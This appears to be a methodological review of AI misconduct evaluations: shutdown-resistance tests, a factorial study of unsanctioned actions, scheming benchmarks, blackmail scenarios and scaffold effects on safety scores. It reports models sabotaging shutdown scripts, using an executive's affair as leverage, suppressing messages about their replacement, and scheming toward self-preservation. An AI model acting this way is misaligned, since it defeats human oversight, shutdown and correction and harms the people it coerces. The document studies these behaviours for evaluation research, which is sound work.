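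Instructions are harder to classify. An order to accept shutdown gives an agent a reason to comply whatever else it wants. If resistance then disappears, the agent may never have wanted to keep running, or it may still want to but obey the order. A 2025 dispute over shutdown tests was largely about this difficulty.

### Shutdown tests and ambiguous instructions

The best-known shutdown tests come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model a set of simple maths problems, which it fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that its computer would shut down. The model could let that happen or keep working by editing or disabling the shutdown script.

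OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of the first 100 runs. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, reports that o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs when Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". The instruction cut o3's odds of sabotage by a factor of about 50. With the same instruction, another OpenAI model, codex-mini, sabotaged the script in 12 runs, and every Claude, Gemini and Grok model complied.

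Some commentators blamed the remaining cases on conflicting orders, since a model cannot both shut down and finish its problems. Palisade therefore added the words "even if you have not completed the task". Codex-mini then sabotaged the script in 47% of runs, up from 12%. The added words probably did not cause the increase, because Palisade had also changed other parts of the set-up. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt had the largest effect. OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions above users', so this move should have made the models more obedient.

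Schlatter and colleagues also tried wordings meant to test for a survival motive. Asking the model to let "the machine" shut down, instead of "yourself", reduced sabotage by o3 but not by other models. Warning the model that it was the only copy and would never run again substantially increased sabotage in every model tested. This increase is consistent with a survival motive, but Palisade thought the models had probably inferred that such an unrealistic situation was fictional.

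Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the instructions were ambiguous. They rebuilt the test from Palisade's transcripts and ran it 1,000 times per wording on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model had to collect all the problems before submitting any answers, so an early shutdown would waste its work. When the first message told Gemini to comply with a shutdown, it did so immediately in 84% of runs. In the other 16%, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

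The researchers then told Gemini that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and that it should keep requesting problems. It complied in every run, even when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Neither o3 nor o4-mini tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs under the same wordings.

The table collects failure rates from these tests and from a later Palisade study of thirteen models, which Thorstad (2026) summarises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

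| Test | Instruction about shutdown | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, first tests | None | o3 | 79% |
| Palisade, first tests | Allow it | o3 | 7% |
| Palisade, first tests | Allow it | codex-mini | 12% |
| Palisade, follow-up | Allow it, even with the task unfinished | codex-mini | 47% |
| Palisade, thirteen models | Comply | Grok 4 | 72% |
| Palisade, thirteen models | Comply, even if this interrupts the task | Grok 4 | 67% |
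| Palisade, thirteen models | Comply, above any other instruction | Grok 4 | 2% |
| DeepMind | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% |
| DeepMind | Comply | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% |
| DeepMind | Comply above all else, and how to do so | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |
| DeepMind | The same, with a threat of replacement | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |
| DeepMind | None, but shutdown comes after the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

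The two teams' percentages are not comparable because the teams counted different things as failures. Palisade counted a failure only when a model avoided shutdown. DeepMind counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem, including a brief look at the files before complying. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro never failed in Palisade's first tests when told to allow shutdown but failed 16% of the time in DeepMind's.

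DeepMind's final wording also fixed a scoring problem. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands because it interpreted this as the way to accept a shutdown, but the scorer counted these runs as failures. Part of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling the model what compliance meant rather than from making it more willing to comply.

The last row of the table is the most informative about motives because, when shutdown comes after the task, a model that wants to survive still has a reason to resist, while a model that only wants to finish its work does not. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all complied every time. However, a model with a weak preference for survival might also comply because it cares more about obeying. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models may have such a preference, and conclude that the test is too sensitive to ambiguity to measure it.

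### Palisade's reply

Palisade answered that neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour could be the whole explanation, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade thought the most likely cause was training that rewards models for completing tasks, which may teach some of them to put finishing the task above following instructions carefully. The two teams therefore agree that the unfinished task is a large part of the cause, but differ on whether the models were really unsure what to do.

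Published figures conflict for the strongest wording, which should settle that question because an order that takes priority "over literally any other instruction" is hard to misread. Thorstad gives a failure rate of 2% for Grok 4, while Live Science reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under Palisade's stricter prompts. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, so Live Science's may be for instructions in the system prompt. If so, the position of the instruction mattered far more than its content. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own version of the test and found them less effective than their own prompts, so two attempts to clarify the same instruction had different effects.

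A reader of Palisade's post rewrote the prompt as a set of scoring rules that gave a model points for shutting down once it had been warned. Across o3, codex-mini and two settings of o4-mini, the models avoided shutdown in one of 400 runs. When the prompt also included a line like Palisade's "never run again" warning, they did so in four of 400. The odds rose by a factor of four, but the counts are so small that they fit either no effect or a large one. The reader took the small increase in the rate as evidence against a survival instinct, but a wording that nearly eliminates a behaviour also makes the effects of other wordings hard to detect.

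Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a worrying goal. In the discussion under DeepMind's post, one critic argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. The theory holds that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a goal a model takes from its prompt is much less dangerous than one it carries between contexts, because developers can override a prompted goal by adding a sentence. The critic therefore thinks the sabotage rate measures something important even if a clearer prompt reduces it to zero, while DeepMind's researchers think the fall to zero shows that the rate mostly measured the effect of the prompt.

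Both positions are based on one kind of task. Thorstad points out that nobody would have been harmed if a model had kept solving maths problems, and that the problem behaviour came mainly from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. Palisade Research acknowledges in *Help keep AI under human control* that behavioural tests have mostly produced existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in a certain way but not when or why it does. It now plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically.

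### Varying twelve factors at once

The UK AI Security Institute has carried out a large study of this type, partly in response to *Lessons from a chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the earlier search for language in apes. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the paper criticised studies of AI propensities for relying on anecdotes and for lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. Controls matter because, for example, a 40% blackmail rate under a threat of replacement is evidence of self-preservation only if the rate is lower without the threat.

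Järviniemi and colleagues registered their research questions in advance and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 test environments. In one environment, an assistant that picks out messages for a chief executive can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI. The researchers call such acts unsanctioned, not misaligned, because some have innocent explanations. They varied the 12 factors below in nearly every environment, setting each at random and independently of the others.

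| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the system prompt states a goal | Instructions to avoid unwanted actions |
| Whether the AI's goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Threat of replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review the AI's actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
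| Whether misconduct would achieve its purpose | Date of the scenario |
| Whether the AI's reasoning is private | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

The strategic factors are those that should matter, according to the theory of instrumental convergence, if a model misbehaves as a means to an end. The statistical model adds up the effects of all 12 on the log-odds:

log-odds of unsanctioned action = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

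F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the factors, c₁ to c₁₂ are their estimated effects, and b is an intercept for each pair of model and environment. For example, if b is −3 and every effect is zero, the rate is 4.7%. If a goal conflict adds 0.7, the rate rises to 9.1%. If an instruction to consult people then subtracts 1, the rate falls to 3.6%. The researchers fitted the equation by Bayesian methods, with starting assumptions that allowed large effects in either direction.

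The largest effects came from stating a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling the model to avoid unwanted actions, and telling it to act independently or consult people. When a stated goal or a conflict had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it raised misconduct in 92% of cases. Threats and private reasoning had less consistent effects. Renaming the reasoning tag or slightly rephrasing the user's request made almost no difference, so results from these tests may be comparable across trivial changes of wording.

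Whether the misconduct would work had only a small effect on the models' behaviour, which is harder to reconcile with a real goal. An agent that suppresses a message to avoid being replaced should care whether the message will reach the executive anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that models respond more to prominent features of the story than to consequences. They add that the clues about whether misconduct would work were often subtle, such as a meeting in a calendar, while threats and conflicts filled several paragraphs. The models may not have noticed these clues.

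### Equal explanatory power

The main finding is that strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal parts of the behaviour. To calculate the shares, the researchers measured how much better the statistical model predicted the runs with the strategic factors alone (A′), with the non-strategic factors alone (B′), and with all 12 (C′). The strategic share is

(A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′

If the three improvements are 60, 50 and 100, the share is (60 − 50 + 100)/200, or 55%. The formula averages what the strategic factors add when they come first and when they come second. The share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data.

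The non-strategic group includes instructions about unwanted actions and independence, and a model that follows them is behaving as its developers intended. The date and the reasoning tag, which should be irrelevant, contributed little. The result therefore does not mean that half of the behaviour was an accident of wording.

The shares also depend on how often each value appeared. A factor that rarely varies explains little, even if its effect is strong. Only 15% of runs included any of the three versions of the instruction to avoid unwanted actions or misalignment, while 75% had a goal conflict. Including such an instruction in half of the runs would probably have raised the non-strategic share without any change in the models. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of frequencies is the natural one, and that it is unclear whether a share of one half is high or low.

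One environment had a large influence on the results for goal conflict. In it, a manager asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the scorer counts a failure to send it as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the manager for clarification first, which may be a sensible response to a tense situation. When the researchers excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly among the more capable half of the models. The finding that capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict therefore depends partly on whether asking for clarification is scored as unsanctioned.

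### Effects instead of rates

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that changes in behaviour are more informative than absolute rates. Researchers who find a model resisting shutdown have usually worked hard to design a scenario in which it does. The rate of resistance they measure could mean that the model has a general tendency towards self-preservation, or that it is so easy to manipulate that a suitable prompt could make it do almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping the rest of the scenario helps to distinguish these explanations, because the threat should matter more than other details only if the resistance comes from self-preservation.

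Effects can also be compared across scenarios with different baseline rates of misconduct. Suppose a threat raises the log-odds of misconduct from −2 to −1, and a more permissive scenario adds 1.5 to both. The threat then raises the rate from 12% to 27% in the original scenario and from 38% to 62% in the permissive one, but it adds 1 to the log-odds in each. The difference in intercepts cancels when an evaluator subtracts the log-odds without the threat from the log-odds with it, so the evaluator can study the threat's effect without knowing how permissive the scenario is.

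Comparing effects between models is less secure, because it assumes that the same change in log-odds means the same thing in each model. Suppose two models misbehave whenever their inclination plus random variation exceeds 2. A threat raises the inclination from 0 to 1 in both models, and they differ only in that the random variation is twice as large in the second.

| | Rate without threat | Rate with threat | Odds multiplied by |
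|---|---|---|---|
| Less random model | 12% | 27% | 2.7 |
| More random model | 27% | 38% | 1.6 |

The first model looks more sensitive to threats when judged by the odds, although the threat shifted both models' inclinations equally. Unequal loadings cause this mistake, and neither more runs nor measuring effects instead of rates would correct it. Comparing two effects within the same model is safer. If a prohibition shifts inclination twice as far as a threat, its effect on the log-odds will be twice as large as the threat's in each model.

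When the researchers analysed several models together, they gave each pair of model and environment its own intercept but assumed that each factor had the same effect in every pair. In psychometric terms, this is close to assuming metric invariance without scalar invariance. Their results cast doubt on the assumption, because adding irrelevant material increased misconduct in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. They suggest letting each model's sensitivities vary between environments, but say this would need many more environments than they could build.

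Comparing models is even harder when the behaviour is rare. GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in 10 of the 11 environments, so nearly all the evidence about its sensitivities comes from the remaining one, where the unsanctioned action was failing to flag an incorrect automated decision. The evidence about models that misbehaved in many environments covers a wider range of acts. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore have more confidence in their results for individual models than in the differences between models.

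### Scenarios chosen because they work

The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first versions of the tests, so they revised the scenarios until some appeared. This can lead to what they call circular analysis. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not the scenario includes a threat. A researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario with a threat and runs each ten times. The chance that at least one version will produce misconduct in two or more runs is better than 80%. If the researcher keeps that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference.

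Larger samples would remove this luck, but a scenario tuned to work with a threat may still depend on details that make sense only with one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each revision on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models, and kept changes that raised misconduct on average. Combinations with a goal conflict were still more common, so the revisions may have favoured them somewhat. The procedure reduces bias in comparisons between factors, but the scenarios were still designed to produce misconduct.

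Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a riskier procedure in *SchemeArena*. They generated scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task, a long-term goal such as self-preservation, and a light hint to pursue that goal. They ran four models on each scenario and kept it only if a judging model found that at least one had schemed. The benchmark has 400 scenarios, and the researchers then varied the goal, the hint, the pressure on the agent and the degree of oversight.

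Across five models, an explicit long-term goal increased scheming more than any other factor. Hints mainly helped agents act on schemes in their reasoning. Monitoring only the agents' actions increased scheming in several proprietary models. All five models also schemed to some extent with every factor switched off. This result does not show how often they would scheme in ordinary work, because the filter had removed every scenario in which no model schemed.

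The filter may also exaggerate the effect of the goal. Every scenario had already produced scheming with a goal and a hint, so some decline was likely when the researchers removed them. The scorer is also a concern because one of its criteria is whether an agent's reasoning reflects long-term objectives beyond the user's task. An agent given such an objective will probably mention it even if it does nothing covert. The UK study also found a large effect of stated goals, which makes the direction of this finding credible, but its size is uncertain.

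### Rewording that should make no difference

A smaller project directly studied prompt changes intended to preserve meaning. In 2026, participants in an AI safety course spent five days testing 14 models for dishonesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. They used GPT-4o-mini to produce 26 variations of their prompts, ranging from typing errors to changes of tone. They expected larger models to be steadier and changes of tone to matter more than typing errors, but found no clear pattern of either kind.

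The design could hardly have revealed one. It used only seven original prompts and ran each variation four times. On a yes-or-no measure, a model with a true rate of 50% would score exactly 50% in only three out of eight sets of four runs. Many scores were also close to 0% or 100%, which left little room for change in one direction. But in the sycophancy test, almost all the models varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording, so rewording seems to have had some effect there.

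The only consistent result was that presenting a question as hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. But a hypothetical question arguably has a different meaning, since flattering a user about an imaginary business plan doesn't encourage anyone to invest in it. Evaluators need to decide whether the construct covers answers to hypothetical questions before they treat such a result as a failure of invariance.

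Schwager and colleagues had a better design for measuring irrelevant variation, though they applied it to personality questionnaires. They used five versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the set of answer symbols, which gave 625 prompts for each persona and item, all meant to be equivalent. They reworded the personas themselves and based the other versions on published research. Answers to two of these prompts differed by an average of half a point to one point on a five-point scale, depending on the model. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the task instruction, and Llama models to whether the answers were labelled with numbers, letters or other symbols.

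Larger models were not reliably more stable. The larger Llama and Qwen models were more stable than the smallest ones, while the larger Ministral and Gemma models were less stable. Stability also did not always indicate a good test. The smallest Llama model hardly reacted to some changes, but the researchers concluded that it was failing to process those parts of the prompt. A misconduct test can look equally stable if the agent never reads the email that contains the threat.

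These results seem to conflict with the tiny effects of tags and rephrasing in the UK study. One possible reason is that all 13 models in the questionnaire study were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Another is that the researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the answer symbols, so the choice of symbols could affect the result directly. Suppressing a message, as an agent might, is a more elaborate action than choosing an answer symbol, and a change of label is less likely to produce it. Nobody has yet varied both model size and response type in one experiment to find out which matters more.

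### When wording changes what the scorer sees

Changing a test's wording can also change the form a behaviour takes without changing how often it occurs. Louis Thomson found a case of this with Prism, a tool that uses AI agents to investigate tests. One agent proposes explanations for a test's results, and three others design changes to the test, run them and compare the transcripts. Prism is a different tool from PrismEval, the statistical method introduced in the University of Washington dissertation *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*.

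Thomson had Prism study the blackmail scenario with GPT-4.1, which blackmailed in about 70% of runs by the original measure. In one investigation, Prism examined two passages that encourage the agent to act on its own. The system prompt describes working independently from the user as a strength, and the user tells the agent not to wait for confirmation. If the agent takes these passages as permission to blackmail, removing them should make blackmail less frequent.

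A detailed check of 25 runs per condition found that GPT-4.1 used the affair as leverage in every run, with or without the passages, but direct threats fell from 80% of runs to 56%. In the other runs, the model used veiled or indirect pressure, such as asking a trusted ally to confront the executive. The test's built-in scorers miss this kind of pressure because they count a run as blackmail only if the model mentions the leverage directly in an email to the victim.

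A scorer that caught every direct threat and nothing else would report a fall from 80% to 56%, which cuts the odds by a factor of about three. The use of leverage had not changed, but the scorer had become less sensitive to it. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the encouragement to act independently had caused much of the blackmail. A detection program that Prism had written for itself had the same weakness, and the rate it reported fell from 85% to 62.5%.

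The difference in direct threats could be due to chance in samples of this size. Prism therefore designed another experiment with a third condition, which replaced the two passages with neutral sentences of similar length. Any change that also appears with the neutral sentences cannot be due to the loss of encouragement. Thomson concludes from the investigation that minor changes to the prompt push GPT-4.1 towards more indirect blackmail.

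Evaluators usually check a scorer by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a single sample of transcripts, but high overall agreement can hide this kind of fault. They would need to check the scorer separately in each condition they want to compare. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 56%, they would need about 60 transcripts of real misconduct per condition, all labelled by a person. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, collecting that many would take about 1,200 runs per condition.

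## Scaffolds and answer formats

A scaffold determines what text reaches the model, which actions the model can take, and which part of its output counts as the answer. Moving a test to a new scaffold can change the test even if nobody edits a scenario. In the Summit Bridge blackmail scenario, an agent has to connect an executive's affair with the plan to replace the agent before it can attempt blackmail. A scaffold that splits the work might send the emails about the affair to one call of the model and the shutdown notice to another, so neither call could produce blackmail. A scaffold that summarises the inbox might leave out the affair. Adding an instruction to check for ethical problems might prompt a refusal, and removing the tool for sending email would make blackmail impossible.

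Splitting the task, omitting material and adding instructions all change the item's content, while removing the email tool changes what the model can do. Either kind of change can lower the blackmail rate without changing θ. To check whether a change in the item lowered the rate, evaluators can restore the missing text and see whether the old rate returns. To check whether a change in ability did, they can tell the agent to perform the action and see whether it succeeds. Ruan and colleagues similarly measure how often agents scheme voluntarily and, separately, how often they succeed when given guidance in their scheming benchmark.

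### Ability and the number of actions

Coding benchmarks show how much scaffolds, which software engineers often call harnesses, can affect ability. *Position* (2026), a critique of these benchmarks, compares leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of command-line tasks. The model's success rate varied by 20 percentage points or more between harnesses, about as much as between model generations. A smaller controlled comparison, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), ran two models on 50 tasks with three harnesses. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

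Similar totals can hide different results on individual items. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model on 570 cases, three times with each of two harnesses, and counted a case as solved with a harness if at least two of the three runs succeeded. The model solved 75 cases only with one harness and 59 only with the other, so the verdicts differed on 134 cases but the totals differed by only 16. Chance probably explains some of the 134, because a case the model solves half the time would often get a different verdict if the same harness ran it again.

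Scaffolds also affect how many actions an agent takes. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), agents using ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, made about three times as many tool calls as agents that planned first and then carried out the plan. Extra actions can raise the rate of misconduct per run even if the agent is no more likely to misbehave at any one step. If an agent has a 1% chance of misbehaving at each action, it will misbehave in about 10% of runs with ten actions and 26% of runs with thirty.

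### Six models and three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 2,617 safety questions, asking each question once directly and once through each of three scaffolds, for a total of 62,808 observations. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The questions came from existing benchmarks on social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones.

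One scaffold was a simple version of ReAct. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could then revise it. In the last, map-reduce, the model broke each question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answered one sub-question, and a final call combined their answers.

Gringras registered his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, so he could not choose them to suit the results. He also blinded the scoring by removing traces of the scaffold from responses before a judging model scored them. Blinding mattered only for the refusal benchmark, which supplied about a fifth of the observations, because the other three benchmarks were multiple-choice and a program extracted the chosen letter.

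He published the study in February 2026 and revised it in October. The revision excludes 2,696 observations, including 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro but had been attributed to Gemini 3 Pro. The main result is the same in both versions, with map-reduce lowering the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (from 75.9% to 68.6% in the revised data). ReAct and the critic each lowered it by 0.8 points in the revised data, compared with 0.7 and 0.6 in February. The table gives the revised changes in percentage points.

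| | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Misconceptions | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Refusals | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The critic's small overall effect combines a clear loss on social bias with a clear gain on misconceptions. In half of the bias questions, the passage does not give enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". In the other half, it does. The critic raised accuracy on the first half from 96.8% to 98.6%, so a test with only those questions would have shown an improvement, but it lowered accuracy on the second half from 84.9% to 67.9%. With the critic, models answered "unknown" more readily, whether or not that was correct.

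The wording of the critic's instructions may explain much of this. In a follow-up, Gringras fixed the number of calls at four and varied only what the instructions told the model to look for. Neutral instructions changed bias scores by less than 4 points in every model. Insistent instructions to look for bias lowered all six models' bias scores, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral). Insistent instructions to look for misconceptions raised all six models' scores on TruthfulQA. Two scaffolds with the same structure can therefore be quite different test conditions.

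### Testing for equivalence

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that two conditions have the same average and check whether the data contradict this. If the data don't, the conditions may be alike, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose a model answers safely in 75 of 100 runs under each of two scaffolds. The observed difference is zero, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +10 percentage points.

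In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin in advance, assume the true difference is at least that large, and claim equivalence only if the data rule this out in both directions. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), has one test for each end of the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Gringras set his margin at ±2 points, which he considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

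His results include every combination of the two verdicts.

| Comparison with direct use | Change | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, all benchmarks | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Critic, refusals | −0.5 | −1.2 to +0.3 | No | Yes |
| Critic, misconceptions | +4.1 | +3.2 to +5.1 | Yes | No |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | +0.2 | −1.5 to +2.1 | No | No |

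The ReAct and critic scaffolds both passed the equivalence test when Gringras pooled the benchmarks, but only 4 of the 12 comparisons on single benchmarks passed. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an online summary of the February version, he writes that most safety papers he has read do not distinguish "no significant difference" from "no meaningful difference".

A margin in percentage points is less suitable for rare misconduct. A rise from 0.2% to 2% would fall within a margin of ±2 points, although it multiplies the odds by about ten. Showing equivalence also takes large samples. If the true misconduct rate is 10% under both scaffolds, evaluators need about 3,900 independent runs per scaffold for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 points. Most tests of AI goals use far fewer runs.

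### A zero average with large effects

Even showing that two averages are equivalent would not establish invariance, because large effects in different models can cancel. This happened with sycophancy under map-reduce. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. It leaves out Gemini because of the misattributed answers.

| | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
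|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | +0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | −0.19 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | +0.05 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | +1.23 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 | +0.02 |

No single change of intercept and loading, applied to all five models, fits the map-reduce results. Evaluators could still have compared the models if map-reduce had shifted every model's log-odds by the same amount, but the gap between Opus and Llama 4 shrank from 38 points to about 2. A lower loading would also shrink the gaps between models, but it could not turn Opus's lead over GPT-5.2 into a deficit of nearly 14 points.

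Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Each sycophancy item describes a user with certain views, and a worker learns of these views only if its sub-question mentions them. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in half of the items. It resisted agreeing in 18.7% of those items and 46.0% of the others. Llama 4 mentioned such details in only a quarter of the items, resisting in 12.4% of those and 35.8% of the others. Leaving out the user's views may therefore have reduced Llama 4's usual tendency to agree. The comparison does not prove this, since the items that led a model to mention politics may also be the ones on which it would have agreed anyway. Either way, each model wrote its own sub-questions, so the models took somewhat different tests under map-reduce.

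### Missing answer options

The losses on social bias and misconceptions probably have another cause. Gringras recorded the text that reached each call in a sample of 150 map-reduce runs. Lettered answer options appeared in 75 of the questions before the model split them, but in at most five of the prompts at any worker position. So the workers were answering open questions, and the final call had to convert their replies into a letter.

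To test this explanation, he added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and reran 200 of the bias and misconception questions. The table shows how many answers were safe.

| | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
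| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

In February, Gringras reported that the first four models recovered 40–89% of the loss. He attributed this part to the change of format and the remaining 11–60% to a genuine effect on alignment. The October version rightly drops that division. The added instruction may have helped the workers in ways unrelated to format, and the unrecovered loss could have several causes. The samples are also small, so GPT-5.2's recovery could be anywhere from 4% to 67%. The experiment does show that much of the apparent loss of safety in four models disappears when the workers can see the options.

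### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

Answer format can change safety scores even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in two forms, with and without answer options. He combined answers from direct use with answers from a scaffold that showed every worker the full question, because the two gave similar totals.

| | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
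|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Safety scores were about 5 to 20 points higher in the open-ended form, possibly because a multiple-choice sycophancy question shows the model an agreeable answer it might not have thought of by itself. Scores on knowledge tests moved the other way, which may be because the options include the correct answer. Format also changed which model was least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 scored best in multiple-choice form (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), and Opus scored best in open-ended form (75.0%, against 60.0%).

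These differences reflect scoring as well as format, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judging model scored the open-ended ones. In February, Gringras argued that a lenient judge would have raised scores on factual questions too. That argument was weak because there were only ten questions about AI, so the interval for their difference runs from −16 to +15 points. The judge also used a separate rubric for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on one and strict on another. In the October version, Gringras accepts that the gaps measure the whole procedure, including the scoring. The bias gap was also unstable, falling from 16.2 points in February to 4.8 in October entirely because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%.

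Scaffolds can also distort scores by changing the format of a model's answers. When Gringras compared two commercial agent frameworks, one appeared to score 48 points higher than the other on the questions about AI. One framework produced single letters and the other produced sentences, and his program had counted the "I" in replies like "I can determine that" as a choice of option I. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. The online summary describes a similar problem in a joint exercise by the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes. They gave one model the same mathematics test and got different results, which they traced to differences in how they extracted answers and in the answer length they allowed.

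### The generalizability coefficient

Many developers and buyers would like one safety score per model. The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how reliable such an average would be if the benchmarks and scaffolds were replaced by others of the same kind:

G = V_m / (V_m + V_ms/n_s + V_mb/n_b + V_r/(n_s n_b))

V_m is the variance between models that persists across all conditions. V_ms measures how much the models' relative positions change with the scaffold, and V_mb measures how much they change with the benchmark. V_r is the remaining variance, and n_s and n_b are the numbers of scaffolds and benchmarks. Suppose V_m is 4, V_mb is 16, and V_ms and V_r are negligible. With four benchmarks, G is 4/(4 + 16/4), or 0.50. With twelve, it rises to 0.75 because differences specific to individual benchmarks average out.

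The February version reported a G of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. Gringras concluded that safety rankings reverse completely between benchmarks and that a general safety dimension does not exist. The calculation cannot support claims this strong. The estimate of V_m comes from a subtraction, so with few models it can be negative, even though a true variance cannot. Gringras got −0.00034 and set it to zero. This made G exactly zero for any number of benchmarks, so his finding that more benchmarks would not help followed automatically.

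After he removed the misattributed Gemini answers and left Gemini out of this analysis, G rose to 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. Without the sycophancy benchmark, it was 0.58. The interval is so wide that the average of the four benchmarks could be useless or very good. That is a sound reason not to base a decision to release a model on this average, but five models and four benchmarks are too few to show whether models have a general disposition towards safety. The four benchmarks also measure different constructs, so a low G would not show that any one of them is unreliable.

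### How far the results apply

Gringras tested Claude Opus 4.6 and also used it to build much of the study's software. The prompts and scoring rules may therefore suit Opus better than other models. When Opus's results were excluded, the loss under map-reduce fell from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer significant. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. Only a replication with independently built software could rule out an advantage for Opus.

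Scaffolds with the same name can have very different designs. On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a map-reduce scaffold built with LangChain, a popular framework, lowered it by 4. The workers in the LangChain scaffold could see the original question. The two versions of the paper also describe the ReAct agent differently. In the February version it has no tools, and in the October version it has a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In neither version can it search the web or use other outside sources, so its small effect may not apply to agents that can.

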